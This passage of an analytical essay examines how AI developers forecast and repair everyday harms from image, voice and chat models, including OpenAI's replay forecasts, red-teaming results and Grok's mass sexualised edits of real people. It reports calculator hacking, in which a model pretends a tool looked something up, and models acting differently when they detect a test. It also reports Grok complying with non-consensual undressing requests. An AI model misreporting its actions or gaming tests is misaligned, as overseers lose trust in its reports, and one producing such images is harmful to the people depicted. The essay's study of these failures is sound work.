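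Persistence matters even if the total number of pictures stays the same. If the 3 million adversarial requests come from 3 million people who each try once, about 1% of those people succeed. If the requests come from 47,000 people who each try 64 times, about half of those people succeed at least once. The second group is smaller, but its members are probably more determined to use the pictures against somebody.

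A fixed set of prompts also can't include an attack that nobody has thought of yet. According to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, outside testers obtained sexual and violent images from ChatGPT in 2026. OpenAI said it had added safeguards. When a new attack works reliably, the failure rate for people who know about it can be far above 1%, regardless of the rate in the system card.

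The formula also counts all 33,000 pictures equally, regardless of severity, though they could include both tasteless cartoons and fake nudes of real people. If 1% were fake nudes, that would be about 330 a week, or 17,000 a year, and those might easily do more harm than all the rest. Readers can't do this calculation from OpenAI's results because the company reports compromising pictures of real people together with several other things.

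Developers could get a better estimate by multiplying volume, failure rate and average damage for each kind of harm, then adding the results. Even that estimate would leave out what people do with the pictures, and this omission is the main complaint of researchers who take the sociotechnical view.

### Two voice tests that disagree

Using prompts from real users does not necessarily solve this problem. According to the card for the GPT-Live voice models, OpenAI used two sets of prompts and got different results.

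The first consists of the recordings mentioned earlier, real conversations that OpenAI's older voice models had handled badly. For the second, the company generated text from its safety policies, aimed at difficult cases and the boundaries of what the policies allow, and converted the text to speech. This let it cover situations too rare to find easily in real recordings.

The table gives the share of safe replies from GPT-Live-1 and from the model it replaced, which powered Advanced Voice Mode.

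| | Real recordings: old model | Real recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: old model | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
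| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The new model clearly improved on illicit behaviour and self-harm, both on the synthetic prompts and on the real recordings. On mental health, unsafe replies to the synthetic prompts fell from 43% to 16%, but the score on real recordings didn't change. On emotional reliance, the model improved on the synthetic prompts and declined on the real recordings, though the decline was not statistically significant. A developer with only the synthetic set would have expected the new model to be much better for lonely or distressed callers.

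OpenAI's explanation is that synthetic prompts contain clear, deliberately constructed risks. Real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. OpenAI adds that failures in real conversations may be subtler and less severe. A model may recognise "I want to hurt myself" but miss that a caller has stopped mentioning anyone else in their life.

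The old model also had more room for improvement on the synthetic set, because OpenAI focused that set more on the weaknesses it expected in its models. The synthetic prompts probably also resemble the examples OpenAI used for safety training, since it wrote the prompts from its own policies.

The medium may also matter. The synthetic prompts reached the models as speech, whereas OpenAI transcribed the real recordings before generating replies. If the models worked from those transcripts, neither set tested how they respond to real people's voices, because the real recordings supplied only the words and the synthetic prompts used a clean artificial voice.

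Both test sets probably make the new models look better than they are. OpenAI chose cases where the old models were weak, so the sets contain many mistakes that the old models made but few that only a new model would make. The results for mental health and emotional reliance are therefore more worrying, because GPT-Live-1 did not improve on its predecessor even on recordings that OpenAI had chosen because the predecessor handled them badly.

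### Replaying ordinary conversations

Neither voice set measures how often the models fail in ordinary calls, because OpenAI picked hard cases for both. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also tested an ordinary mix of conversations. It took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, deleted the last reply in each and had GPT-5.5 write a new one. Software then labelled the new replies. OpenAI estimated that about 56 in 100,000 would potentially break its policy on harassment.

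On OpenAI's difficult prompts, the same model gave an unsafe answer on harassment 17.8% of the time, about 300 times as often. The two figures are compatible because the difficult prompts are ones OpenAI's models had struggled with.

The estimate covers the model alone, so OpenAI expects fewer violations in the finished product, where other safeguards apply. It also admits several sources of error and calls some of these biases significant. What people ask changes over time, as do OpenAI's processing and grading. The conditions of a real conversation are hard to recreate, particularly if the model used tools such as web search. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates sometimes differed from the real ones, whereas an exact method would have reproduced them.

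### How the forecasts turned out

Developers can check forecasts like these after release, which is a great advantage over other safety tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour by having it write new replies in conversations originally held with GPT-5.2. They then measured the real rates in about 700,000 conversations from two weeks in March 2026.

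The researchers publicly registered their forecasts before the release. They later improved the method and revised the forecasts, but did so before looking at the results.

They compared the replay method with two simpler ones. The first was to guess that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. The second started from scores on OpenAI's difficult prompts and converted them into real-world rates. For each kind of content, Williams and colleagues fitted the equation

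log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*

where *x* is the share of difficult prompts that a model failed, *q* is its failure rate in real use, and *α* and *β* are numbers chosen to fit past models. They had only three past models to fit, so the line for each kind of content rests on three points.

The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for the 11 kinds of forbidden content.

| Kind of content | Forecast from replay | Estimate from difficult prompts | GPT-5.2's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
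|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | – | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
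| Mental health | 3.1 | – | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

The replay method predicted violation rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did for six of the nine kinds of content where both gave an estimate. The difficult prompts were especially inaccurate for extremism and nonviolent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 had passed every one of them but still produced violations in use. For nonviolent wrongdoing, the equation predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 16 times as high. For extremism, it predicted 0.1, and the real rate was 4.6.

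On average across all 20 behaviours, replay was no more accurate than guessing that nothing would change. That guess was hard to beat because many rates barely changed between the two models. Where a rate changed by at least half, replay was more accurate than that guess in 8 of 11 cases. Developers most need to know about these large changes before a launch, but they can't tell in advance which behaviours will change that much.

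GPT-5.4 also produced 8 of the 11 kinds of forbidden content more often than forecast. Across all 11 kinds, the forecasts added up to about 222 violations per 100,000 replies, but the actual total was 312.

The most troubling example is emotional reliance, where replay predicted a small improvement but the real rate rose to two and a half times that of GPT-5.2. The method replaces only one reply per conversation, so it could miss a dependence that the model encourages gradually. That may not be the reason, since the researchers found no meaningful improvement in its predictions when they simulated several replies.

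### Better or worse, if not by how much

A developer may care less about the exact rate of a harm than about whether it will become more common. Williams and colleagues examined this across three launches, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In the 13 cases where the real rate of some forbidden content changed substantially, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 12 times, and the difficult prompts did so 7 times.

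That gap is partly due to extremism, where no model failed any of the difficult prompts. The prompts therefore predicted no change at any of the three launches, and the researchers counted each prediction as a miss. Without extremism, replay scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10. Replay still looks better, but ten cases are too few to say confidently how much better.

Some of the wrong predictions would have mattered. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on the difficult prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the failure rate in real use rose by two thirds. Replay's prediction was also wrong. This seriously weakens the argument that a new model is safe to release because it scores no worse than the old one, a comparison OpenAI bases mainly on difficult prompts.

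OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) reports that its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 might mean a real rate of about 7 or 15. The largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web search tool to do arithmetic and acts as if it had looked something up. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. The researchers calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

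### What replay can't yet forecast

The main gap for multimodal models is that Williams and colleagues excluded every conversation with an attached file, for technical reasons, so their results offer little evidence about how a model handles uploaded photographs. The method doesn't seem to rule out images. A developer could run last month's picture requests through a new image generator and count the unsafe results. But new features attract new kinds of requests, and last month's data would not include them. For example, it would contain no usable requests for animations if the old product couldn't make them.

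Replay also misses rare harms. OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 4 billion pictures a week, a harm at that rate would still happen 20,000 times. Adversarial tests remain the better way to look for such failures, though they can't show how common the failures are.

Another advantage of replay is that models don't seem to identify it as a test. A model may behave better than usual when it detects that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of transcripts from traditional tests. This doesn't show that models can identify tests for everyday harms, because the traditional tests mostly covered coding, mathematics and scheming, and OpenAI builds many of its everyday-harm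 tests from real conversations.

Outsiders can't normally replay a company's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. They had newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these. The resulting rates of misaligned behaviour were typically within a factor of three of the rates in real use, which is surprisingly close given the age of the conversations. The estimates were much less accurate for behaviour that depends on tools and long tasks. WildChat contains only written conversations, so it doesn't cover voice calls.

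### The same attacks on two generations of models

Developers often infer a new model's risks from those of an earlier one. Google, for example, inferred the severe risks of Gemini 3 Flash from those of Gemini 3 Pro. A study by researchers at the data company Appen provides some evidence on how well safety from everyday harms carries over between model generations.

For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), Ford, Van Doren and Dix had 26 experienced red teamers write 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half the prompts combined text with a picture, and the other half were text-only equivalents that used the same tricks. In May and June 2025, the team gave the prompts to four models from different companies. People who didn't know which model had written each answer rated it from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful).

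The team later gave the same prompts to a successor of each model. The two rounds produced 82,256 ratings. The table shows the percentage of ratings in which raters found any harm, and the percentage in which they considered the answer very or extremely harmful.

| Older and newer model | Any harm, older | Any harm, newer | Very or extremely harmful, older | Very or extremely harmful, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
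| GPT-4o and GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 19.2 | 26.6 | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 (Anthropic) | 10.7 | 19.1 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large (Mistral) | 62.4 | 54.9 | 37.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni (Alibaba) | 38.6 | 33.9 | 20.5 | 18.2 |

The companies ranked in the same order in both rounds, with Claude models the safest and Pixtral models the most harmful. A company's past record was therefore a reasonable guide to how it would compare with the others, but a poor guide to whether its next model would improve. On the measure of any harm, the two safest families got worse and the other two got better.

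Whether OpenAI's GPT-5 was more dangerous than GPT-4o depends on which levels of severity are counted, so a single failure rate isn't enough to compare them. GPT-5 gave more answers that people considered harmful, but most of the increase was in the "mildly harmful" category, which the raters' instructions describe as having a negligible impact. Ratings of moderately harmful rose slightly, from 5.8% to 7.2%, while ratings of very or extremely harmful fell by about two fifths.

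The change probably has a lot to do with refusals. Raters marked 63% of GPT-4o's answers as flat refusals, compared with 0.4% of GPT-5's. Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models on safe completions, and a partly helpful answer is more likely to strike someone as slightly harmful than a flat refusal is. Claude's flat refusals also fell, from 13% to about 1%, but its more serious failures became slightly more common.

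The GPT-4o results did not predict how pictures would affect GPT-5. With GPT-4o, raters reported harm in 30% of their ratings of answers to text-only prompts, but in only 9% for prompts with pictures. For GPT-5 the figures were 26% and 27%, so a developer who assumed that prompts with pictures would remain safer would have missed a threefold increase in reported harm for those prompts.

The study had 17 raters in the first round and 12 in the second, so some of the change may reflect stricter or more lenient raters. Differences between raters can't explain all of the change, since the families' ratings moved in different directions. Raters also agreed less about GPT-5 and Claude than about most other models, though they usually differed by only one step on the scale.

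The prompts may also have favoured the newer models. When a model refused during the first round, Ford and colleagues let the red teamers revise the prompt and try again, which could have tailored the prompts to the older models' weaknesses. New prompts written against GPT-5 might have produced more failures.

The team tested only single exchanges in American English, and it accessed the models through APIs, where it couldn't see which filters were running. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6, so the percentages don't show how its current models behave. Because the red teamers wrote every prompt to provoke harm, the study, like OpenAI's image test, doesn't measure how often real users send similar prompts.

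## Whether everyday harms can be put right after release

Forecasts of harm will sometimes be wrong, so developers also rely on fixing problems after release. They can usually correct the model, but they can't always undo the harm it has already caused.

Four questions help to decide whether a developer can reasonably learn about a harm after release:

- How soon does someone notice? A developer can't fix a problem that nobody reports.
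- Does the fix reach every copy? Retraining a model doesn't delete the pictures it has already made, or change versions of the model that people have downloaded.
- Can the victim recover? Someone who gets a silly answer loses a few seconds, but someone whose colleagues have seen a fake nude can't make them forget it.
- Was the victim a user? Users can read the warnings, complain or stop using the product. The people in their photographs can't.

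### Grok's edited photographs

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Grok has an account on X, so people can send it requests in the middle of a conversation, and everyone can see its replies. On December 29, 2025, according to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people. Many used it to make women and children in photographs appear undressed or in bikinis.

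Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making and posting a fake sexual picture used to take four steps: finding a suitable tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the picture in private and posting it somewhere else. Grok combined these into a single public request, so the picture was published as soon as it was made.

xAI does not appear to have published any tests of the feature before launching it. The nearest public documents are the risk reports that X must produce every year under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three reports so far mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse images as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only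 two or three people for most of 2025.

A tester who uploaded a photograph and typed "put her in a bikini" would have found the problem within minutes. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a CNN report that, at an earlier meeting, Musk had expressed frustration with restrictions on Grok's image and video generation. Vergnolle argues that the company had removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If so, more testing could have prevented the harm only if the company had also acted on the results.

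### How many pictures Grok made

On December 31, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. From then until January 8, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). A forecast based on the earlier traffic would have been far too low, even if the developer had measured exactly how often Grok complied with requests.

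Three groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexual. For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, examined a random sample with help from AI. AI Forensics published its estimate in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on January 5, before X had imposed any restrictions.

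| Source | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Men, women or children in sexual positions, in revealing clothing or covered in suggestive fluid | 65% | 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | – |

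The definition of a sexualized image adds more uncertainty to the 3 million figure than the sample size does. The Center counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, which would include Musk's picture of himself. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Center's count as 12,995 of 20,000 images, and a random sample of that size should be accurate to within one percentage point. The number of victims is also uncertain, because neither the Center nor the Times checked whether each person had agreed to the picture.

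The estimate for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and calculated that Grok had made more than 23,000 in 11 days. Because the sample contained so few of these images, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle writes that there were "at least" 23,000, but that is the middle of the range.

All three estimates cover only the pictures that Grok posted publicly on X. They exclude pictures that people made privately with Grok's app and website, and a victim might never learn that such a picture existed.

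### What the restrictions changed

On January 8 (January 9, according to The Independent), X limited image creation to paying users, and the number of pictures fell sharply. On January 14, it added limits on undressing people, saying it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. By then the feature had been available for 16 days. The pictures had been public from the start, so a lack of evidence didn't cause the delay.

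The new limits did not apply to Grok's app or website. Even on X, Conger and colleagues found that Grok now ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Fontana and colleagues measured how much abuse remained. They sampled public conversations with Grok from February 19 to March 27 and examined 50,041 in which it had made a picture. Their software flagged 2,643 in which a user had asked Grok to sexualise a real person and Grok had done so. After combining the software's labels with human judgements, the researchers estimated the number at about 1,500, or 3% of the conversations examined. That is about 40 a day in their sample alone, and the abuse continued throughout the period.

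The drop from 65% to 3% exaggerates the improvement because the Center counted any revealing picture, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person. The 3% may also be too low, because the images in another 1,436 conversations were no longer available. Users or moderators may have deleted them, and abusive pictures are probably more likely than others to be deleted.

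A rule about bikinis was a weak fix because only 5% of users in the abusive conversations asked for swimwear. Of these users, 60% wanted more revealing clothing, 54% wanted a sexualised outfit and 42% wanted clothes removed, with many asking for more than one change. Users often made a series of small edits that might not look serious on their own, so Fontana and colleagues recommend safeguards that assess the whole conversation.

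Reports of failures continued. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok would sexualise pictures of people even when users said those people had not consented.

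### What the repair left behind

Restricting Grok did not remove the pictures it had already posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on January 15. Some images remained available by direct link after X removed the posts. X also could not delete copies people had saved.

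On January 5, one woman wrote about a picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission." Of the targets Fontana and colleagues identified, about 81% appeared to be women or girls, and 23% were private individuals. Some victims used X, but that gave them no control over what others asked Grok to do with their photographs.

Deleting a picture doesn't necessarily restore the victim's life. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study of image-based sexual abuse, which includes sharing real intimate pictures without consent. Clare McGlynn and others interviewed 75 people for the study and found that the harms went beyond immediate distress to isolation and a breakdown in victims' relationships.

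Victims may also struggle to get a picture removed. In a 2024 audit that Fontana and colleagues describe, researchers reported nonconsensual sexual images to X, which removed none of them within three weeks. When the researchers made copyright complaints instead, X removed the images quickly. This remedy is awkward because the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, not to the person in it.

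Since May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove nonconsensual deepfakes within 48 hours of a report. Indicator doubts that the rule covers bikini pictures and notes that victims themselves still have to find and report the images. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading.

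Official investigations have moved much more slowly than the pictures spread. The European Commission and authorities in Britain, France, India, Malaysia and the United States began inquiries. Ofcom opened its investigation in January and could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In October, Ofcom began the phase in which it decides whether X broke the law. The Commission's case was still open when Vergnolle wrote about it on December 3.

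By early December, neither regulator appears to have ruled on Grok. The Commission's €120 million fine against X was for its blue checkmarks, which regulators considered deceptive (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A fine over Grok might make the next developer more careful, but it would come a year too late to protect the people in the pictures.

### Sora 2 and people who had not opted in

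OpenAI was more cautious with its video generator Sora 2. Before the launch in September 2025, it identified the use of people's likenesses without consent as a risk. At first it limited invitations and restricted uploads of pictures showing realistic people, so users couldn't simply animate a stranger's photograph the way Grok's users could edit one.

Even so, some videos showed people who had not agreed to appear. OpenAI had allowed videos of historical figures, and users made disrespectful ones of Martin Luther King Jr. In October 2025, OpenAI and King's estate said in a joint statement that the company had paused such videos at the estate's request. OpenAI also let representatives of other historical figures ask it to stop using those figures' likenesses. The actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness had also appeared in videos without his consent. Later that month, OpenAI expressed regret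 in a joint statement with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

OpenAI responded within weeks, but in both cases the complaints came from people it could hardly ignore. A schoolteacher has no estate or union to negotiate for her, and may not know that a video exists. If she had registered her likeness with the app, she could find and delete the videos that used it, but not copies posted elsewhere.

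OpenAI's note on ending the Sora product in April 2026 gives no reason, so the closure isn't evidence that the likeness problem was too hard to solve. Closing a product stops it from doing further harm, but doesn't remove the videos that people have saved.

### Why published weights are harder to repair

X and OpenAI could restrict Grok and Sora 2 because both ran on company computers. When a developer changes a hosted model, everyone's next request goes to the new version. The developer can also add a filter, ban an account or turn off a feature.

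A developer gives up most of this control by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has downloaded them can leave out the filters, retrain the model to comply with requests it used to refuse, or keep running the old version after the developer releases a safer one. The developer also can't see what these people do with the model, so it may not find out that anything needs fixing.

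Developers of downloadable models have reason to test for uses they don't intend. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes downloadable models that classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI did not intend them for chat, but tested their safety in chat because anyone could use them that way. The developer of a downloadable image generator would also need to test it without filters and after someone has tried to retrain it.

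Fontana and colleagues cite research from 2025 that found many downloadable models for making sexual deepfakes on the hosting sites Hugging Face and Civitai. The sites could delete these models, but people who had already downloaded them would keep their copies. Fontana and colleagues also cite a study that found that a new US regulation did not reduce activity on three forums where people make sexual deepfakes.

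Still, being able to repair a model does not reduce the harm it does before it is repaired. According to Conger and colleagues, one of the largest deepfake forums hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok, a hosted model, published at least 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days. Videos and images aren't directly comparable, but the difference shows how much a large audience and an easy tool can matter.

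A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can host the model first, while the developer can still correct mistakes. This would reveal some problems before they became permanent, but not those that appear only when people retrain the model.

### What monitoring can catch

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced an image classifier on November 16, 2026. The classifier scores how likely each image is to show child sexual abuse, and a separate signal indicates whether such an image may be AI-generated. OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main US reporting system.

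The classifier can find abuse images that no one has identified before. It complements hash matching, which can find only known images because it compares an image's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of confirmed ones. Once experts have confirmed a new image, its fingerprint can help other services find copies. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends shared lists of fingerprints, including one for AI-generated images. Sharing fingerprints comes closer than most remedies to reaching every copy, but it works only on services that check the lists.

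OpenAI tested the classifier on images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abuse images (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so the share of correct flags would rise from 10% to 19%. OpenAI also reported that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse, which is the same finding expressed differently.

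The classifier saves reviewers time and means strangers inspect fewer innocent pictures. OpenAI does not claim that the classifier catches more abuse, and the comparison can't show how many abuse images both tools missed.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported different kinds of results. At fal, which runs image and video models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. The video company invideo AI said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which makes moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. The 72% and 90% figures can't confirm each other, because the first is a share of the flags and the second is a share of the abuse present in a test.

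The most worrying result is that the main signal detected 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other groups. If the test set resembles real cases, Black children get much less protection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out this gap in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, but they praise OpenAI for publishing the figures. Other makers of such classifiers don't publish theirs, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether their tools are any better.

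OpenAI warns that its classifier's results may differ on other services and that a score alone can't establish that an image shows abuse, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). Experts still have to review the images it flags. OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it approves. These organisations must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). People who run a downloaded image generator at home don't have these obligations.

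Monitoring can also interrupt a user before they do more harm. When ChatGPT users look for abuse material, OpenAI now removes the conversation, suspends access for 24 hours and shows a warning that directs them to specialist help. Repeated violations can lead to a ban or a report to the authorities. These measures may prevent another offence, but they can't undo the abuse of a child shown in an uploaded photograph.

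### Which harms can wait until after release

The table applies the four questions to harms from several products. The last column is a judgement about where most of the evidence should come from.

| Harm | Who is hurt | How soon someone notices | What may remain after a fix | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals | Usually the user | Within days | Lost time | Use after release |
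| Inaccurate historical pictures | Viewers | Within days | Offence and some false beliefs | Use after release |
| Wrong descriptions for blind users | The user | Often late | Usually little, but possibly an allergic reaction | A limited trial |
| Bad medical advice | The user or a relative | Weeks later, or never | Untreated illness | Tests and a trial before wide release |
| Emotional reliance | The user, family and friends | Over months | Damaged relationships | A study before wide release, then monitoring |
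| Fake nudes of real people | Usually someone else | Quickly in public, perhaps never in private | Copies and lasting distress | Proof before release |
| Sexual images of children | A child | Often only if software or a reviewer finds them | Copies and lasting harm | Proof before release |

Correcting mistakes after release works well for needless refusals because the people affected notice them, complain and get most of the benefit of a fix. It also worked fairly well for the errors in Gemini's historical pictures, since Google could suspend the feature and few people suffered lasting harm. Delaying a model for months to eliminate either problem would probably harm users more than the mistakes would.

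Harms from medical advice and emotional reliance are harder to put right after release because users may not recognise them. Complaints are therefore a poor way to find out, for example, that a chatbot has persuaded people to ignore a melanoma. Forecasts can also miss these harms, as OpenAI's did with emotional reliance in GPT-5.4. For such harms, a developer needs to follow a limited group of users over time before giving a new feature to everyone.

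Fake nudes and sexual images of children fail nearly every test of whether a harm can be put right after release. The victim usually isn't the user, copies spread beyond the developer's reach, and removing them doesn't undo the harm. A reasonable standard of proof would be that ordinary people, given several days and allowed to reword their requests, rarely get such an image from the finished product, since no test could show that a generator will never produce one. Grok would have failed this standard on the first morning. The developer should decide what "rarely" means before testing and publish the result.

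Until a product passes assessment, its developer can leave out the risky feature and release the rest, as OpenAI did when it restricted uploads of realistic people to Sora 2. This inconveniences someone who wants to remove a stranger from a holiday photograph, but in most cases that person loses very little by waiting a month to edit it.

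## Who should judge whether the evidence is enough

OpenAI and Google each write the safety policy for their own models, design most of the tests, grade the answers and decide whether the results are good enough for release. Critics object that a company should not control every step of the assessment when it gains from the launch.

Developers have good practical reasons for testing their own models. They have the model before anyone else, can switch off its filters and can see what people ask it. They can also quickly repeat a test on each new version.

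Developers can also respond to failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. An outside examiner with a fixed set of prompts would probably have missed these failures and could not have paused access.

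The critics' objection doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. When GPT-5.5 scored badly on hateful text, OpenAI sensibly looked for grading mistakes and found them. But a company has much less reason to look for grading mistakes behind a score of 99%, where correcting them would probably make the model look worse. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, since it says outside assessors provide "additional protections against self-confirmation".

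Developers have access to the model, can test it quickly and hold data on how people use it. These are strong reasons for them to run the tests, but weaker reasons for them to set the passing threshold alone or to be the only people who check the grading.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can judge a developer's decision only if they see the evidence in time. In spring 2025, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after making the model available to the public as a "preview". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that critics accused Google of breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had reneged on its commitments, and that a fuller technical report would follow with the final version.

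Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called Google's six-page model card "meager". He was mainly concerned that it lacked results from red teaming, which includes attempts to get instructions for biological weapons from the model. He suggested that Google had either not finished its safety tests or decided to withhold the results until it released the model to all users.

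The second explanation is more charitable, and a limited preview can be a good way to find problems. But Google was also making this model widely available to American college students. A student who gets bad medical advice from a preview is no better off than one who gets it from a finished product, so the results should be published by the time the public can use the model.

Google did publish the longer report, and later answered 100 questions about its practices for researchers at Stanford University. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives a point for each adequate answer. Google got no point for its risk evaluations because, although it had disclosed results for its four areas of severe risk, it had not done so for each of its six kinds of harmful content, which include hate speech, harassment and unsound medical advice. For these kinds of content it gave only broad results,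 such as one for all requests containing images.

Google added that its remaining failures were mostly explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often in creative writing such as historical fiction. This tells readers where the failures are but not how common they are. (The scoring is crude, since a company that published nothing about its risk tests would also get zero.)

Google's answers were part of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which compared 13 companies on the same 100 questions about each company's most important model. The table covers some of the questions about testing and shows how many companies disclosed enough to earn the point on each.

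| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of whether its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its safeguard tests | 0 |

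Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the difference between the first row and the later ones. Good results on ability tests help sell a model, while results on risks could help someone sue the company. If they are right, easier testing alone will not close the gap.

OpenAI did better than most companies in the index, earning 60% of the points on risks and 80% on safeguards, compared with 20% and 40% for Google. Midjourney and xAI scored zero in both categories. Midjourney is the only company in the index whose main model produces pictures, and X launched Grok's photo-editing feature the same month the index was published.

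The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this probably overstates the decline in disclosure, because Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the questions and made some of the others stricter. The index also measures disclosure, not safety, so a company could score well by publishing alarming results. Still, outsiders can't check results that a company doesn't publish.

### Results with and without safeguards

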